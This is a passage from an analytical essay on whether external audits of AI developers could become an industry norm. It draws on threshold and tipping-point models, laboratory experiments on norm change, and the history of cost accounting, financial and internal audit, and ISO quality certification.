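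The choice therefore depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose that admitting to AI use lowers trust in a firm by 18 points and that exposure would lower it by 30. Staying silent then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 60%. A company that reports its own safety incident likewise accepts a certain loss to avoid a larger possible one, and it has more reason to report if employees, customers or outside researchers are likely to reveal the failure anyway.

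The comparison with audits is weaker because disclosing AI use means admitting to something many people dislike and regard as a shortcut. Announcing an audit involves no such admission. Even for AI use, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which examined how much detail news articles should give about their use of AI, found that only some disclosures reduced readers' trust.

The follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), matters more for Hanson's claim because it offers a reason why rarity itself might arouse suspicion. Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company whose managing director had just dismissed a colleague by letter. Half the participants saw that he had drafted the letter with ChatGPT. They gave him an average trust score of 2.38, against 2.81 from the others. They also found his way of working less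 typical, and people who found it less typical tended to think him less committed to his job and less authentic.

Schilke and Reimann argue that an unusual practice puts people on alert and makes them look harder at the motives behind it. Once the practice is routine, people may not look at all, even if they would still have objections. In the Bayesian account of adverse signals, by contrast, the rarity of a practice counts against a firm only if troubled firms are more likely to adopt it. If Schilke and Reimann are right, an early audit could attract some suspicion simply because it is unusual. But they only measured how typical people thought the director's behaviour was and did not vary how typical it was, so the experiment can't establish that unusual behaviour caused the distrust.

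### Which inference will people draw?

Whether silence counts against a firm depends largely on who adopts audits first. If the developer with the best safety reputation is the first to invite auditors, it is hard to argue that only insecure companies do so, and its rivals can follow without embarrassment. If a developer with a mediocre reputation goes first, the leaders may decline audits to avoid looking like it. In Britain, having audits was already common practice, so suspicion fell on the companies that stopped.

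Unravelling also needs comparable results. A developer that announces an audit but doesn't publish the results gives its rivals no results to beat. Published results give the best developer a reason to go first and the next best a reason to follow. But if each developer can choose which results to publish, customers need to know how many evaluations it commissioned. Otherwise a developer could commission several, publish only the most flattering and look as good as a rival that passed them all.

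Customers must also know that a silent developer could have been tested. The British lenders knew this about every company they dealt with. Customers of an AI company often don't know whether a suitable test exists, whether a competent evaluator was free to run it, or whether it would have exposed trade secrets. These excuses are much less convincing when several rivals have already taken a standard test, and they weaken with each further rival that takes it.

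## Why would there be a tipping point, and where does it lie?

If an industry can settle with either no audits or universal audits, there must be a tipping point between them, a level of adoption that divides the two outcomes. Below it, an audit costs a firm more than it brings in, so the few firms that have adopted audits tend to drop them. Above it, firms without audits do worse than firms with them, and tend to adopt them too. The position of the tipping point depends on what audits cost and how strongly outsiders react to them.

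### The adoption curve

As before, *v* is a firm's benefit less cost apart from reputation, *D(a)* is the extra suspicion of adopters when their share is *a*, and *k* is the harm each unit of suspicion does:

gain from adopting = *v* − *k* × *D(a)*

Suppose that audits cost slightly more than they bring in, so that *v* is −1, and that *k* is 10. Let *D(a)* be 0.5 − *a*. The first adopter then looks 50 percentage points more likely to be troubled than its rivals, and the last firm without an audit looks 50 points more likely to be troubled than the rest. (The gaps in the earlier market of 1,000 firms were of roughly this size.) The formula becomes:

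gain from adopting = −1 + 10 × (*a* − 0.5)

The gain is −6 when no firm has adopted, so nobody wants to go first, and 4 when every firm has, so nobody wants to leave. It is zero at *a* = 0.6, the tipping point. If 59% of firms have audits, adopters lose a little, some drop out, and each departure lowers the gain for those that remain. At 61%, holdouts gain by joining, and the industry moves towards full adoption.

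A subsidy of 2 for each audited firm would raise *v* to 1 and lower the tipping point to 0.4. Adoption still would not start, because the first adopter would lose 4. A donor would have to pay more than 6 to persuade a firm to go first. But the donor could stop paying once adoption had passed 60%, because firms would then want audits even without the subsidy.

For any *v* and *k*, the tipping point on this curve is 0.5 − *v*/*k*, if that value is between 0 and 1. If outsiders reacted only a tenth as strongly, so that *k* was 1, the gain from adopting would be −0.5 even when every other firm had adopted, and universal adoption would not last. Red-team disclosure may be in this position. Developers have an honest reason not to publish, so staying silent may never hurt them enough to outweigh the trouble of publishing.

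The straight line is a simplification, since suspicion of adopters could disappear suddenly when one respected company joins, or never arise if sound firms adopt first. There can still be a tipping point in the second case. If *D(a)* starts at zero and falls steadily to −0.5, the gain is −1 + 5*a*, and the tipping point is at 0.2.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) used a similar breakdown to survey research on changing social norms in developing countries. It separates the value people place on an action in itself, the action's material payoff, and the effect of what others do. Campaigns can target any of the three. For audits, that could mean convincing executives that audits find useful things, making audits cheaper, or changing what customers think of companies that adopt them.

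### Six firms with different thresholds

The curve treats all firms as alike. In the 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied what happens when people differ. Schelling's best-known model explains how a neighbourhood can become segregated as residents leave because others of their own colour have left. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, he applied the same reasoning to seminar attendance, applause and daylight saving time, and his main finding was that one set of preferences may allow several stable outcomes.

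In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. If a share *r* has acted so far, then the share who will have acted at the next step is *F(r)*, the share of people whose thresholds are at or below *r*. The process stops when *F(r)* equals *r*.

We can use the adoption curve to set thresholds for six firms that value audits differently. Suppose each firm counts how many of its five rivals have adopted audits and adopts them too if it would at least break even.

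| Firm | *v* (benefit less cost, leaving out reputation) | Threshold (rivals that must adopt first) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | −1 | 3 |
| E | −3 | 4 |
| F | −5 | 5 |

A adopts by itself. One adopter is enough for B to follow, two are enough for C, and so on until all six firms have audits. Now suppose that B values audits a little less, so that its *v* is 1 and its threshold is 2. A still adopts, but B and C each need two others to adopt first, so adoption stops at one firm, even though the average *v* has fallen only from 0 to about −0.3.

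Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, all of whom riot. If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots. He pointed out that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. Likewise, if only one AI company has outside auditors, the others are not necessarily firmly against them.

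He found a similar jump when thresholds follow a bell curve with the average fixed at 25. As he increased the standard deviation, a measure of how much thresholds vary, the number of rioters rose slowly to about six. Once the standard deviation passed about 12.2, nearly everyone rioted.

An agreement between two firms can restore the chain of adoption. If A and B (whose threshold is 2) commit to audits together, C sees two adopters and joins, followed by D, E and F. B loses 2 while A is the only other adopter, but once everyone has joined, B is 6 better off with an audit than it would be as the only firm without one.

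The chain can also run backwards. If a new chief executive at A cancels its audits, F, which needs five other firms to be auditing, has only four and stops auditing. That leaves E with three when it needs four, so it stops too, followed by D, C and B. If D had cancelled instead, E and F would also have stopped, but A, B and C would have continued. Every other firm's audits therefore depend on the firm that was keenest at the start, even when audits look universal and secure.

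Not every industry is so fragile. If the thresholds were 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, all six firms would adopt, and any three could leave without causing another to follow. The model also assumes that a firm leaves as readily as it joined, so it may understate how hard adoption is to reverse. Like the British companies that dropped their auditors, an AI company that dismissed its evaluators would probably face questions that a company that never had evaluators would not.

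Firms also pay more attention to some rivals than to others. Granovetter considered a man with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100 where 48 people are rioting. He would hold back if he gave everyone equal weight. But if he counts each of his 20 friends twice, and 15 of them are rioting, the share he perceives is 52.5%, and he joins. In the broken chain, B would follow A without any agreement if A were its closest competitor and B counted it double.

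### Support that nobody voices

The firms in this example can act without knowing each other's thresholds, but anyone predicting what they will do needs to know them. That is difficult because people often hide what they want. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly supporting an arrangement one privately dislikes because dissent is risky. He used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Each person who speaks out makes it safer for the next, so a regime that looks secure can collapse in weeks.

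Executives at several AI companies might each want outside auditors but say nothing, because proposing them would sound like accusing colleagues. Each would then take the others' silence for opposition, and an analyst who interviewed them would judge the industry to be far from its tipping point when a single announcement might be enough to reach it. Falsification could also work the other way. Once audits are respectable, executives who hope to avoid them will praise them in public. Support would then look stronger than it is, and one or two departures could reveal its weakness.

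### The smallest group that can tip the rest

A government or donor that wants audits to spread needs to persuade only some companies. *Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) studied games in which one player's choice makes the same choice more attractive to others. It proved that with enough players, some group that leaves out at least two players can move all the rest from one stable state to the other by changing its own choice. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) named the smallest such group the minimum critical coalition and showed that in its model this group is also the cheapest to win over.

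Their simplest example has ten players. A player who stays out gets 4, and a player who joins gets 1 for each other player who has joined. Once five have joined, everyone else does better by joining too. If staying out gives only 0.5, the others do better by joining once a single player has joined.

In a more surprising example, the players get different payoffs for staying out. Player 1 gets 0.91, player 2 gets 1.82, and so on up to player 10, who gets 9.1. If player 1 joins, nobody follows, because player 2 would get 1 for joining and 1.82 for staying out. But if player 10 joins, player 1 follows, because joining now pays 1 rather than 0.91. Player 2 then gets 2 for joining, which beats 1.82, and eventually everyone joins. The player least inclined to join can therefore tip the whole group. Each of the others needs one more member than the players numbered below it can provide. Player 1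 cannot be that extra member because the chain already depends on it joining.

Player 10 can also cause all the others to leave. When all ten have joined, it gets 9 but would get 9.1 outside, so it gains 0.1 by leaving. Player 9 is then better off leaving too, and the rest follow, which cuts player 1's payoff from 9 to 0.91.

Heal and Kunreuther also show that when each player affects all the others equally, the smallest group consists of the players whose joining does most to make joining worthwhile for the rest. Among AI companies, that might be the developer whose practices customers treat as the industry standard, whether or not it is keen on audits.

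Sometimes the first mover helps others by lowering their costs. American companies paid to redesign engines and refineries for unleaded petrol, which made it cheaper for other countries to adopt. Germany switched before Italy, and because many German tourists drove to Italy, parts of the country sold unleaded petrol before the law required it. The first AI companies to have thorough audits may similarly pay to develop test methods and contracts that later companies can copy.

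These models explain how a small group can move a large one, but not how the small group forms. Centola (2013) modelled how it forms and found that the structure of social ties, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, and small local coalitions can let self-interested people build a critical mass on their own. The agreement between A and B is one such coalition.

Firms can also end up with a practice they would rather did not exist. Heal and Kunreuther draw on Avinash Dixit's 2003 theory of clubs with entrapment, in which people join a club only because others have. In the table of six firms, once every firm has an audit, none stands out, so customers think as well of each firm as they did when there were no audits, leaving aside anything the auditors find. D, E and F are then worse off by 1, 3 and 5 than if audits had never caught on. They keep their auditors because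 any one of them that dropped its audit alone would lose 5 in reputation. Granovetter described something similar among delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to steal cars but lost status if they held back.

The example covers only the effects on firms, so it doesn't show that entrapment is a reason to oppose the spread of audits. If auditors find a flaw that would have harmed the public, most of the benefit goes to people outside the industry, and it may outweigh the reluctant firms' losses.

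### What happened in laboratory groups

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a tipping point directly. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired group members at random, showed both partners a picture of a face and asked each to type a name for it. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partner's. Every group soon settled on one name.

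The researchers' accomplices then began using a different name and never switched back. In the five groups where they made up 21% of members or fewer, the old name remained dominant, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other members ended up using the new name. Two of the groups differed by only one accomplice, and the new name took hold only in the group with the extra accomplice.

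Centola and colleagues say that the critical share is not always a quarter. In their model, it depends on how many past rounds people remember, and it is smaller when memories are short. Their experiment also favoured change, because one name was as good as another and people who switched risked only failed matches along the way. Adopting an audit costs a company money and may expose its mistakes. Few companies would naturally act like the accomplices, who kept using the new name no matter how often it failed to match.

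Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a case where people do care which option wins. They divided 1,020 students into 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In each round, every student chose blue or green and was paired with another at random. At first, all of them earned more from blue. Their preferences then switched one by one, in random order, until everyone would earn more from green. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger for someone whose colour was rare. Everyone would eventually have been better off if the whole society had moved to green, but the first to move lost money.

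If *b* is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the largest penalty, the tipping point in their model is 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*. The researchers changed one feature at a time and ran six societies in each condition. Since *b* was positive, the tipping point was always below half. The formula for the adoption curve has the same form, with *v* in place of *b*. If audits cost companies more than they bring in, *v* is negative and the tipping point is above half, so a committed minority would not be enough.

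| What was different | Tipping point | Societies that moved to green |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
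| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the first four conditions, the model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 societies. In the model, the practical limit is a tipping point of about 35%, above which too few people are willing to move early. The model also fits the outcomes of all ten groups in the naming experiment.

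Andreoni and colleagues told the students in advance how preferences would change, so hidden preferences can't explain the failures to switch. Members of the societies that stayed with blue could work out that most people had come to prefer green, but they were unsure whether others would act. This may be why a poll helped so much more than fast information, which mostly showed that everyone else was still choosing blue. Where the students set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, apparently to avoid losses during a changeover. Companies that discourage a rival from going first would be doing much the same.

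Six societies per condition are too few to rank the remedies precisely. The poll clearly beat the baseline, but a difference of three successes to none could be luck, and so could five to three. Early movers tended to be more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform. Even in societies that switched, most early movers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

### When conformity is not enough

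Both experiments used groups of people in similar circumstances. *The promise and the peril of using social influence* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020) argues that this similarity matters. It uses mathematical models and simulations to examine whether campaigns against female genital cutting can rely on families copying each other. Families in some societies continue the practice partly because they fear that an uncut daughter will not find a husband. If all families had the same threshold, a campaign would only need to bring enough of them past it. But families differ in how they view the practice itself, and these differences can remove the tipping point even if every family would follow a large enough majority.

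A large industry could have the same problem. Suppose half of its firms are keen and will adopt audits once 10% of all firms have, while the other half are reluctant and will adopt only once 90% have. A campaign that permanently wins over 20% of firms will then bring in every keen firm, but adoption will not reach 90%. It will stop at 50% if the campaign wins over only keen firms, and at 60% if it picks firms at random. If the campaign wins over only reluctant firms, adoption will reach 70%, because the keen firms will adopt anyway.

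Efferson and colleagues reach the same general conclusion. Campaigns often start with the people who are easiest to persuade, which leaves the hardest cases to social influence. In their basic model, starting with a random group instead never does worse and often does better, and starting with the most resistant people does at least as well as starting with a random group. But a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities found that resistant people are less likely to respond to a campaign at all. In the simulations, who was targeted mattered much less than how people felt beforehand. Change spread widely if most people were open to it and hardly spread if most were opposed.

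In the threshold model of *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), the same intervention can tip a population into adopting a new behaviour, have little effect or cause a backlash, depending on people's preferences and the cost of the behaviour.

### What a percentage means for six companies

The 25% threshold from the naming experiment can't be applied exactly to an industry of six companies. In the experiment, groups failed at 21% and succeeded at 25%, but in an industry of six, the share goes from 17% to 33% when a second company joins. Andreoni and colleagues calculate that chance has little effect on their model's predictions when a society has at least ten members, so it may matter more in an industry of six.

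Chance matters a lot in a group this small. Suppose each of six firms is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 5. All six adopt about 36% of the time. About 33% of the time none adopt, because no firm has a threshold of 0. The rest of the time, adoption stops partway. So six companies drawn from the same range of attitudes could all adopt audits or all go without, depending on whether one happens to be willing to start and others to follow.

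The percentage also depends on which companies customers count. Four audited companies are 67% of an industry of six, which is above the 60% tipping point in the first example. If customers also count 14 smaller developers, the same four are only 20%. A bank choosing between three suppliers might count only those three.

Finally, expressing the tipping point as a share assumes that companies are interchangeable. Students in the experiments had anonymous partners, so they could respond only to how often they met each name or colour. AI executives know who their rivals are, watch some closely and ignore others, and can arrange to announce something on the same day. To predict whether audits will spread, it would be more useful to know which competitor each company would follow, and which companies would keep their auditors if that competitor dropped its own, than to know that a quarter of a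 laboratory group was once enough to tip the rest.

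## How did internal audit and cost accounting become normal?

If Hanson's thought experiment matches history, people who proposed cost accounts while they were rare would have met the objection that they were accusing somebody of theft. Adoption would have stayed low until something pushed it past a tipping point, after which firms without cost accounts would have come under suspicion. Historians have studied how cost accounts became normal, as well as outside audits of company finances and internal audit, in which a company's own employees examine its records and operations. They have found plenty of resistance, but most of it had causes other than the implied accusation of theft.

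### Manufacturers who did not know their costs

Detailed cost accounts were most useful in firms that had grown too large for the owner to watch in person. Fleischman and McLean's *Management accounting* describes the New England textile mills of the early nineteenth century, where professional managers compared costs between mills, periods and products. Early cost accounts were also used to check on people. Between 1717 and 1744, a royal textile mill in Guadalajara, Spain, used cost records to control waste and monitor the productivity of workers and managers.

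British factories seemed slow to follow, though later research in company archives found much more costing than older historians had supposed. Those historians argued that high profit margins made careful costing unnecessary, that few people had the skill to do it, and that owners kept good methods secret from rivals. Fleischman and McLean report that scholars still disagree about secrecy, since consulting engineers and mine managers carried methods from one site to another. But as long as a firm keeps its cost accounts private, customers and lenders can't tell whether it has any, so they can't think worse of it for having them, and only people inside the firm can take offence.

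*Relevance Lost* (1987), an influential and much-criticised book by H. Thomas Johnson and Robert Kaplan, argues that cost accounting grew because it was useful to managers of large American companies with many divisions in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It also argues that by the 1980s American managers were relying on cost systems that no longer suited their businesses. If so, firms can keep using a practice long after it stops giving them the information they need.

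American trade associations began a campaign for better cost accounts around 1909. *From Categorical Imperative to Learning by Categories* (Schneiberg and Berk, 2010) traces its start to commercial printers who had gathered in New York to discuss a price war. Their attempts to fix prices had failed, and some now blamed their own ignorance of costs. Printers were accepting work below cost to keep the presses busy, without knowing they were losing money.

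A printer who doesn't know his costs can hurt his rivals. Suppose a job costs $100 to print, but one printer thinks it costs $80 and bids $90. He wins the job at a $10 loss, taking it from a rival who knows the true cost. The rival therefore has a good reason to teach him cost accounting. This may explain why associations were often happy for non-members to use their methods, a willingness that Howard (1923) noted in *The Acceptance and Installation of Uniform Methods of Cost Accounting*, a pamphlet for the US Chamber of Commerce.

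To interest their members in cost accounting, associations asked them to estimate the cost of the same product. The estimates varied by 15% for steam fittings, 139% for printing and 250% for drugs. Howard reported that sixty estimates for a gallon of standard paint ranged from $2.02 to $3.18. Real differences between factories could not explain such gaps, and metal casters realised that many of them were guessing. These manufacturers were embarrassed that they didn't know their own costs, which they could learn by keeping cost accounts.

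The Federal Trade Commission, founded in 1914 to police unfair competition, joined the campaign under Edward Hurley, a former tool manufacturer. In *Government and Business*, Hurley (1916) promised industry the government's "active constructive aid", and the commission set up a department to work on cost systems with the associations. Business welcomed this. *The National Chamber of Commerce* records a 1917 resolution urging the commission to keep working to make uniform cost accounting universal.

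Even so, uptake was modest. Schneiberg and Berk give figures for 1925:

| Involvement in the new cost systems | Associations | Industries | Share of manufacturing industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least took part in discussions | 246 | 95 | about 30% |
| Had a cost system in some form | 74 | 46 | over 13% |
| Had a fully developed system | 34 | 21 | over 6% |

The table counts associations, so the share of firms using the systems may have been quite different. But sixteen years of promotion, with government help for much of that time, had clearly not led to rapid adoption.

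Howard's pamphlet explains why, quoting people who had tried to persuade manufacturers. One association executive said he had faced inertia, confidence in old systems, unwillingness to pay, fear of figures, and the example of shrewd competitors who seemed to do well without cost accounts. He added that a factory superintendent might prefer his boss not "to know too much about the facts". Nobody in the pamphlet objects that a cost system would imply theft. Manufacturers may have been reluctant to admit this worry, but Howard was writing for people who had to overcome objections, so he had good reason to include it if it was common.

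Like the managers in Hanson's other explanation, the superintendent feared what the records would show. That fear would not have faded even if every other factory had kept cost accounts.

Outsiders did suspect that competitors who met to compare costs might be fixing prices, and some of the associations had tried to. After court decisions about the lumber and linseed oil industries had confused the law, the Chamber of Commerce asked Nelson Gaskill, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, whether the meetings were legal. He replied in December 1922 that in his personal opinion they were, and that no one should condemn a lawful activity by presuming an unlawful purpose. Howard printed the letter in full. The practice was useful but might look bad to an important audience, and its promoters got reassurance from an official rather than waiting for the practice to become common.

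### Foremen and stopwatches

Suspicion is easier to find on the factory floor. Howard warned managers to expect at least passive opposition from employees, including loyal ones who regarded the system as red tape. He told managers to convince each employee that it was not meant to "check him up" or "get something on him". That suspicion resembles the accusation in Hanson's example and fits the models in which staff read a new control as a sign of distrust. Howard thought managers could overcome the opposition by explaining the system in advance and sharing the figures with foremen, who could use them to find savings.

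Some complaints had more ordinary causes. One foreman turned against the whole system because he had to fill in a separate form for every small item of material his department used, which took an unreasonable amount of his time.

Workers reacted much more strongly to time study, in which an engineer with a stopwatch measured how long each task took. It was part of scientific management, the programme associated with the engineer Frederick Taylor. *Impact of World War II on cost accounting at the Sperry Corporation* (Fleischman and Marquette, 2003) reports that many workers found it humiliating. In 1911 it reportedly provoked a strike at the Watertown Arsenal, a government weapons factory, and from 1915 to 1949 Congress banned it in government arsenals and shipyards. Workers resented the distrust, but they also feared that managers would use the results to divide skilled jobs into simple ones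 and devalue their labour.

The engineers' measurements were useful for standard costing, which compares what a product actually costs with what it should cost. Textbooks made standard costing famous, but only 152 of 818 firms (19%) in a 1938 survey used it to value their unfinished goods. Fleischman and Marquette mention union opposition, complexity and expense as possible reasons. The cost accountants also partly blamed themselves. Schneiberg and Berk quote J. P. Jordan, a president of their national association, admitting that they had tried to "ramrod" elegant systems down their clients' throats. Many of the systems went unused.

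### What wartime buyers demanded

A large customer can make a supplier disclose its costs. During the First World War, the American government used cost-plus contracts, which EBSCO's *U.S. Government Begins Using Cost-Plus Contracts* describes as repaying a contractor's costs and adding a guaranteed profit. The profit could be a fixed sum or a percentage of the costs. Under a 10% contract, a supplier that spends $100 earns $10, and one that lets its costs rise to $150 earns $15. Such a supplier has to record its costs to be paid, but has a reason to keep them high. Fleischman and Marquette cite an estimate by Bernard Baruch, who ran the War Industries Board, that contracts of this type cost American taxpayers an extra $15 billion.

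Historians disagree about how much the First World War changed cost accounting. In *Parallels between US and UK cost accountancy*, Fleischman and Tyson (2000) report Anne Loft's conclusion that British cost accountancy "came into the light" during the war. Cost accountants in both countries founded national associations soon afterwards. But Boyns (2005) examined the archives of British firms and rejected Loft's claim in *Illuminating the darkness*. Fleischman and Tyson found little evidence of standard costing in America either during the war or under the National Recovery Administration, which supervised industry codes of conduct during the Depression. Accountants had expected a great deal from those codes. In an October 1933 speech, *Accountants and the Recovery Act*, Wellington told colleagues that trade associations would need their help with developing uniform cost systems and with "policing"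 under the codes. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 1935.

The Second World War made military contractors more aware of their costs, according to Fleischman and Marquette. The government had replaced percentage contracts with fixed fees and later fixed prices, and published rules on which expenses it would repay. Contractors complained about the burden rather than the implied distrust. A Westinghouse manager said that 100 people had to spend time on the government's questionnaires. One public accountant complained that officials cared more about how firms presented their costs than about whether firms controlled them. Any buyer who imposes a check risks the same mistake, which can lead to ceremonial adoption, where firms adopt the form of a practice without changing how they work. Wartime shortages even led managers at Sperry, which made aircraft components, to suspend the methods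 they had taken from scientific management.

The wartime buyers distrusted their suppliers, but every contractor had to supply figures, so supplying them did not suggest that a particular firm was dishonest. Firms that might have been embarrassed to volunteer their accounts could say that the customer required them.

### Auditors who were thought to catch thieves

The association between accountants and theft is much clearer in the early history of outside audits. *The Auditor's Guide of 1869* (1988) describes a book from that year, possibly the first about auditing in America, that promised a complete exposition of "Bookkeeper's Frauds". The accounting historian William Samson says in the University of Alabama's *Founding Fathers Were Among First Auditors* that preventing and detecting fraud has always been the reason to audit.

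Anyon (1925), in *Early Days of American Accountancy*, recalled practising in New York in the 1880s, when the country had only a few dozen public accountants. Some businessmen thought an accountant was worth employing only to detect "fraud, embezzlement and stealing". Hetty Green, a wealthy New Yorker, considered hiring Anyon to expose the wrongdoing of an estate's executors. If many of a firm's customers and partners thought accountants were only for detecting fraud, hiring one might well have made the firm look as though it had been robbed.

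Anyon blamed the slow growth of his profession mainly on its members. Most knew little beyond bookkeeping, many felt no great duty to be accurate, and they could not persuade businessmen that they were honest. A firm with a difficult problem often borrowed a bank clerk instead of hiring an accountant, which was cheaper than going to a lawyer. Many other businessmen thought of an accountant as an experienced bookkeeper or a man who could add very quickly. They would have thought an audit pointless rather than incriminating.

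One of Anyon's clients, the New York, Ontario & Western Railway, was by his account the first American railway to have public accountants certify its annual statements. He believed that its shareholders had never found fault with the statements in the decades since. Anyon was not a neutral witness about his own client, but if volunteering for an audit had damaged the railway, he might have had trouble keeping its business for nearly forty years.

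*Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) provides much better evidence. It used software to find audit statements in the old annual reports of 1,528 American public companies. Fewer than 30% of public companies had an auditor in 1900, but about 80% did by 1933. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the next year, and the SEC soon required audits of companies listed on stock exchanges. The high figure for 1933 is consistent with earlier work by the economist George Benston, who collected data on audit rates in 1926 and 1934 for companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

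Bourveau and colleagues estimated the law's effect by comparing companies it covered with others, including railways and companies traded outside the exchanges. They also allowed for the upward trend in audits that had begun decades before. They estimated that the law raised the audit rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the differences between the groups were statistically insignificant. They found no clear improvement in the share prices or trading of companies that the law forced to hire auditors.

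Several things had already persuaded companies to hire auditors. Investors are reluctant to give money to managers they cannot watch, so managers who want to raise money benefit from having an independent person check their accounts. Audit rates rose as the stock market grew, as more auditors became available, and after corporate scandals, especially accounting ones. Companies without auditors began to hire them somewhat faster from 1929, the year of the crash. In April 1932, the New York Stock Exchange began asking companies that applied for a listing to commit to annual audits.

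If investors had thought much worse of the audited minority in 1900, that minority should have shrunk, but it grew by about 1.5 percentage points a year. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that being audited sent a strong adverse signal. There is also no obvious tipping point, although a national average could hide sudden changes within individual industries, and a chain reaction among firms with different thresholds can also produce a gradual rise.

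There is also less evidence of suspicion towards companies without auditors than Hanson's example suggests. Companies that never hired an auditor were, on average, larger and more profitable than the rest. Their shares traded less easily, but they were more likely to pay dividends, which may have reassured investors who mainly wanted income. Some may have been railways, which federal examiners already inspected. However, the Swedish financier Ivar Kreuger had resisted audits of his group of companies, which turned out to be a pyramid scheme when it collapsed in 1932. Some historians think the scandal contributed to the new securities laws, so his resistance did look bad, at least in hindsight.

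As audits became standard, auditors began to promise less. In 1931 New York's highest court held in *Ultramares v. Touche* that outsiders who relied on an audit could sue the auditor for gross negligence, not just fraud. Around the time the SEC was created, auditors moved from testifying to a company's financial position towards giving an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted principles. Their statements became about 50% longer, but more of the text covered the same few topics in every report. Investors could compare the statements more easily, but probably learned less about what was unusual at each company.

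### From catching fraud to advising managers

Outside auditors also helped spread internal audit. Brink (1978), in *Internal Auditing*, recalls that in 1941 only a "small proportion" of the organisations that needed an internal audit department had one. Existing departments mainly protected assets, detected fraud and checked that junior staff followed accounting procedures. Outside auditors, worried that their clients were becoming too large and complicated to check, then recommended new departments and often recruited and trained the staff.

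In 1938, investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $10 million of inventory and overstated what customers owed it by more than $8 million. Its outside auditors had followed the accepted procedures of the time and missed all of it. The profession responded by requiring auditors to observe inventories and to confirm debts with the customers who owed them. The scandal also made the SEC take more interest in how auditors worked. But the company's president had run the fraud, and the typical internal audit department of the period was better placed to catch fraud by clerks than by a president, because it reported to a fairly junior finance executive.

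Brink was one of the founders of the Institute of Internal Auditors, which began in 1941 with 24 members and had over 16,000 by 1978. The encyclopedia entry *Institute of Internal Auditors* puts membership at more than 110,000 at the beginning of 2006, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (2021) counted more than 210,000. These figures include members outside America, and a single bank may account for fifty members, so they show how the profession grew but not what share of firms had an internal audit department.

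The Institute of Internal Auditors' *History of The IIA* attributes the demand for internal auditing to companies that operated in many places and employed thousands of people. A head office far from its branches needs someone to check their records, even if it has no reason to suspect a particular branch manager. Banks and insurers were more likely than other companies to have their internal auditors report directly to the board. Brink attributes this to the large amounts of cash and securities their staff handled. Theft was an open reason for these checks, but a bank clerk could take them less personally because they applied to everyone who handled money, which fits Schnedler and Vadovic's experiments.

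After the Second World War, internal auditors also began to examine whether operations were efficient and profitable, a service known as operational auditing. Brink, an enthusiast, says this attracted more capable people to the job and raised their pay and status. Operational auditing gave managers a reason unrelated to dishonesty to welcome internal auditors, so *v* in the adoption curve rose. Hanson's account doesn't include this possibility, because in his example cost accounts do the same thing throughout and only the number of users changes.

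Lawmakers and stock exchanges pushed the remaining companies to adopt internal audit, usually after a scandal. In the 1970s, investigators found that hundreds of American companies had made questionable payments, many of them bribes to foreign officials. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 banned such bribes and required listed companies to keep accurate books and adequate internal controls. An internal audit department was an obvious way to check those controls, though the act didn't require one. Speaking in 1978, Brink described a general loss of confidence in business leaders and said that boards, managers and outside auditors all looked to internal auditors for help. In 1987 the Treadway Commission, a private body that studied fraudulent financial reporting, recommended that every public company have an effective internal audit function.

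The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, required managers of public companies to report each year on their internal controls over financial reporting. WorldCom's own internal auditors had uncovered the fraud there. In 2003 the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange rule requiring listed companies to have internal audit.

The rule let a company hire an outside firm to do the work, as long as that firm didn't also audit its accounts, and set no minimum number of auditors. Once the rule was in force, investors could learn nothing about a listed company from the fact that it had internal auditors, but they could still learn something from how many it employed and whether those auditors could take bad news about the chief executive directly to the board.

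## How did quality certification spread, and did it stay informative?

Quality certification spread mainly because big customers wanted their suppliers to have it, and the law played a smaller part than it had in the spread of internal audit. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts 1,474,118 certificates under ISO 9001, the standard in the ISO 9000 family that firms are certified to.

A quality certificate attests that an organisation has documented how it works and follows its own documents, not that its product is good. *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) explains that a firm first writes a quality manual, with a procedure for each activity from reviewing contracts to inspecting finished goods. An outside auditor then checks the manual and whether staff follow it. A lockmaker whose locks are easy to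 pick could in principle pass, as long as its staff make and inspect every lock as the manual describes.

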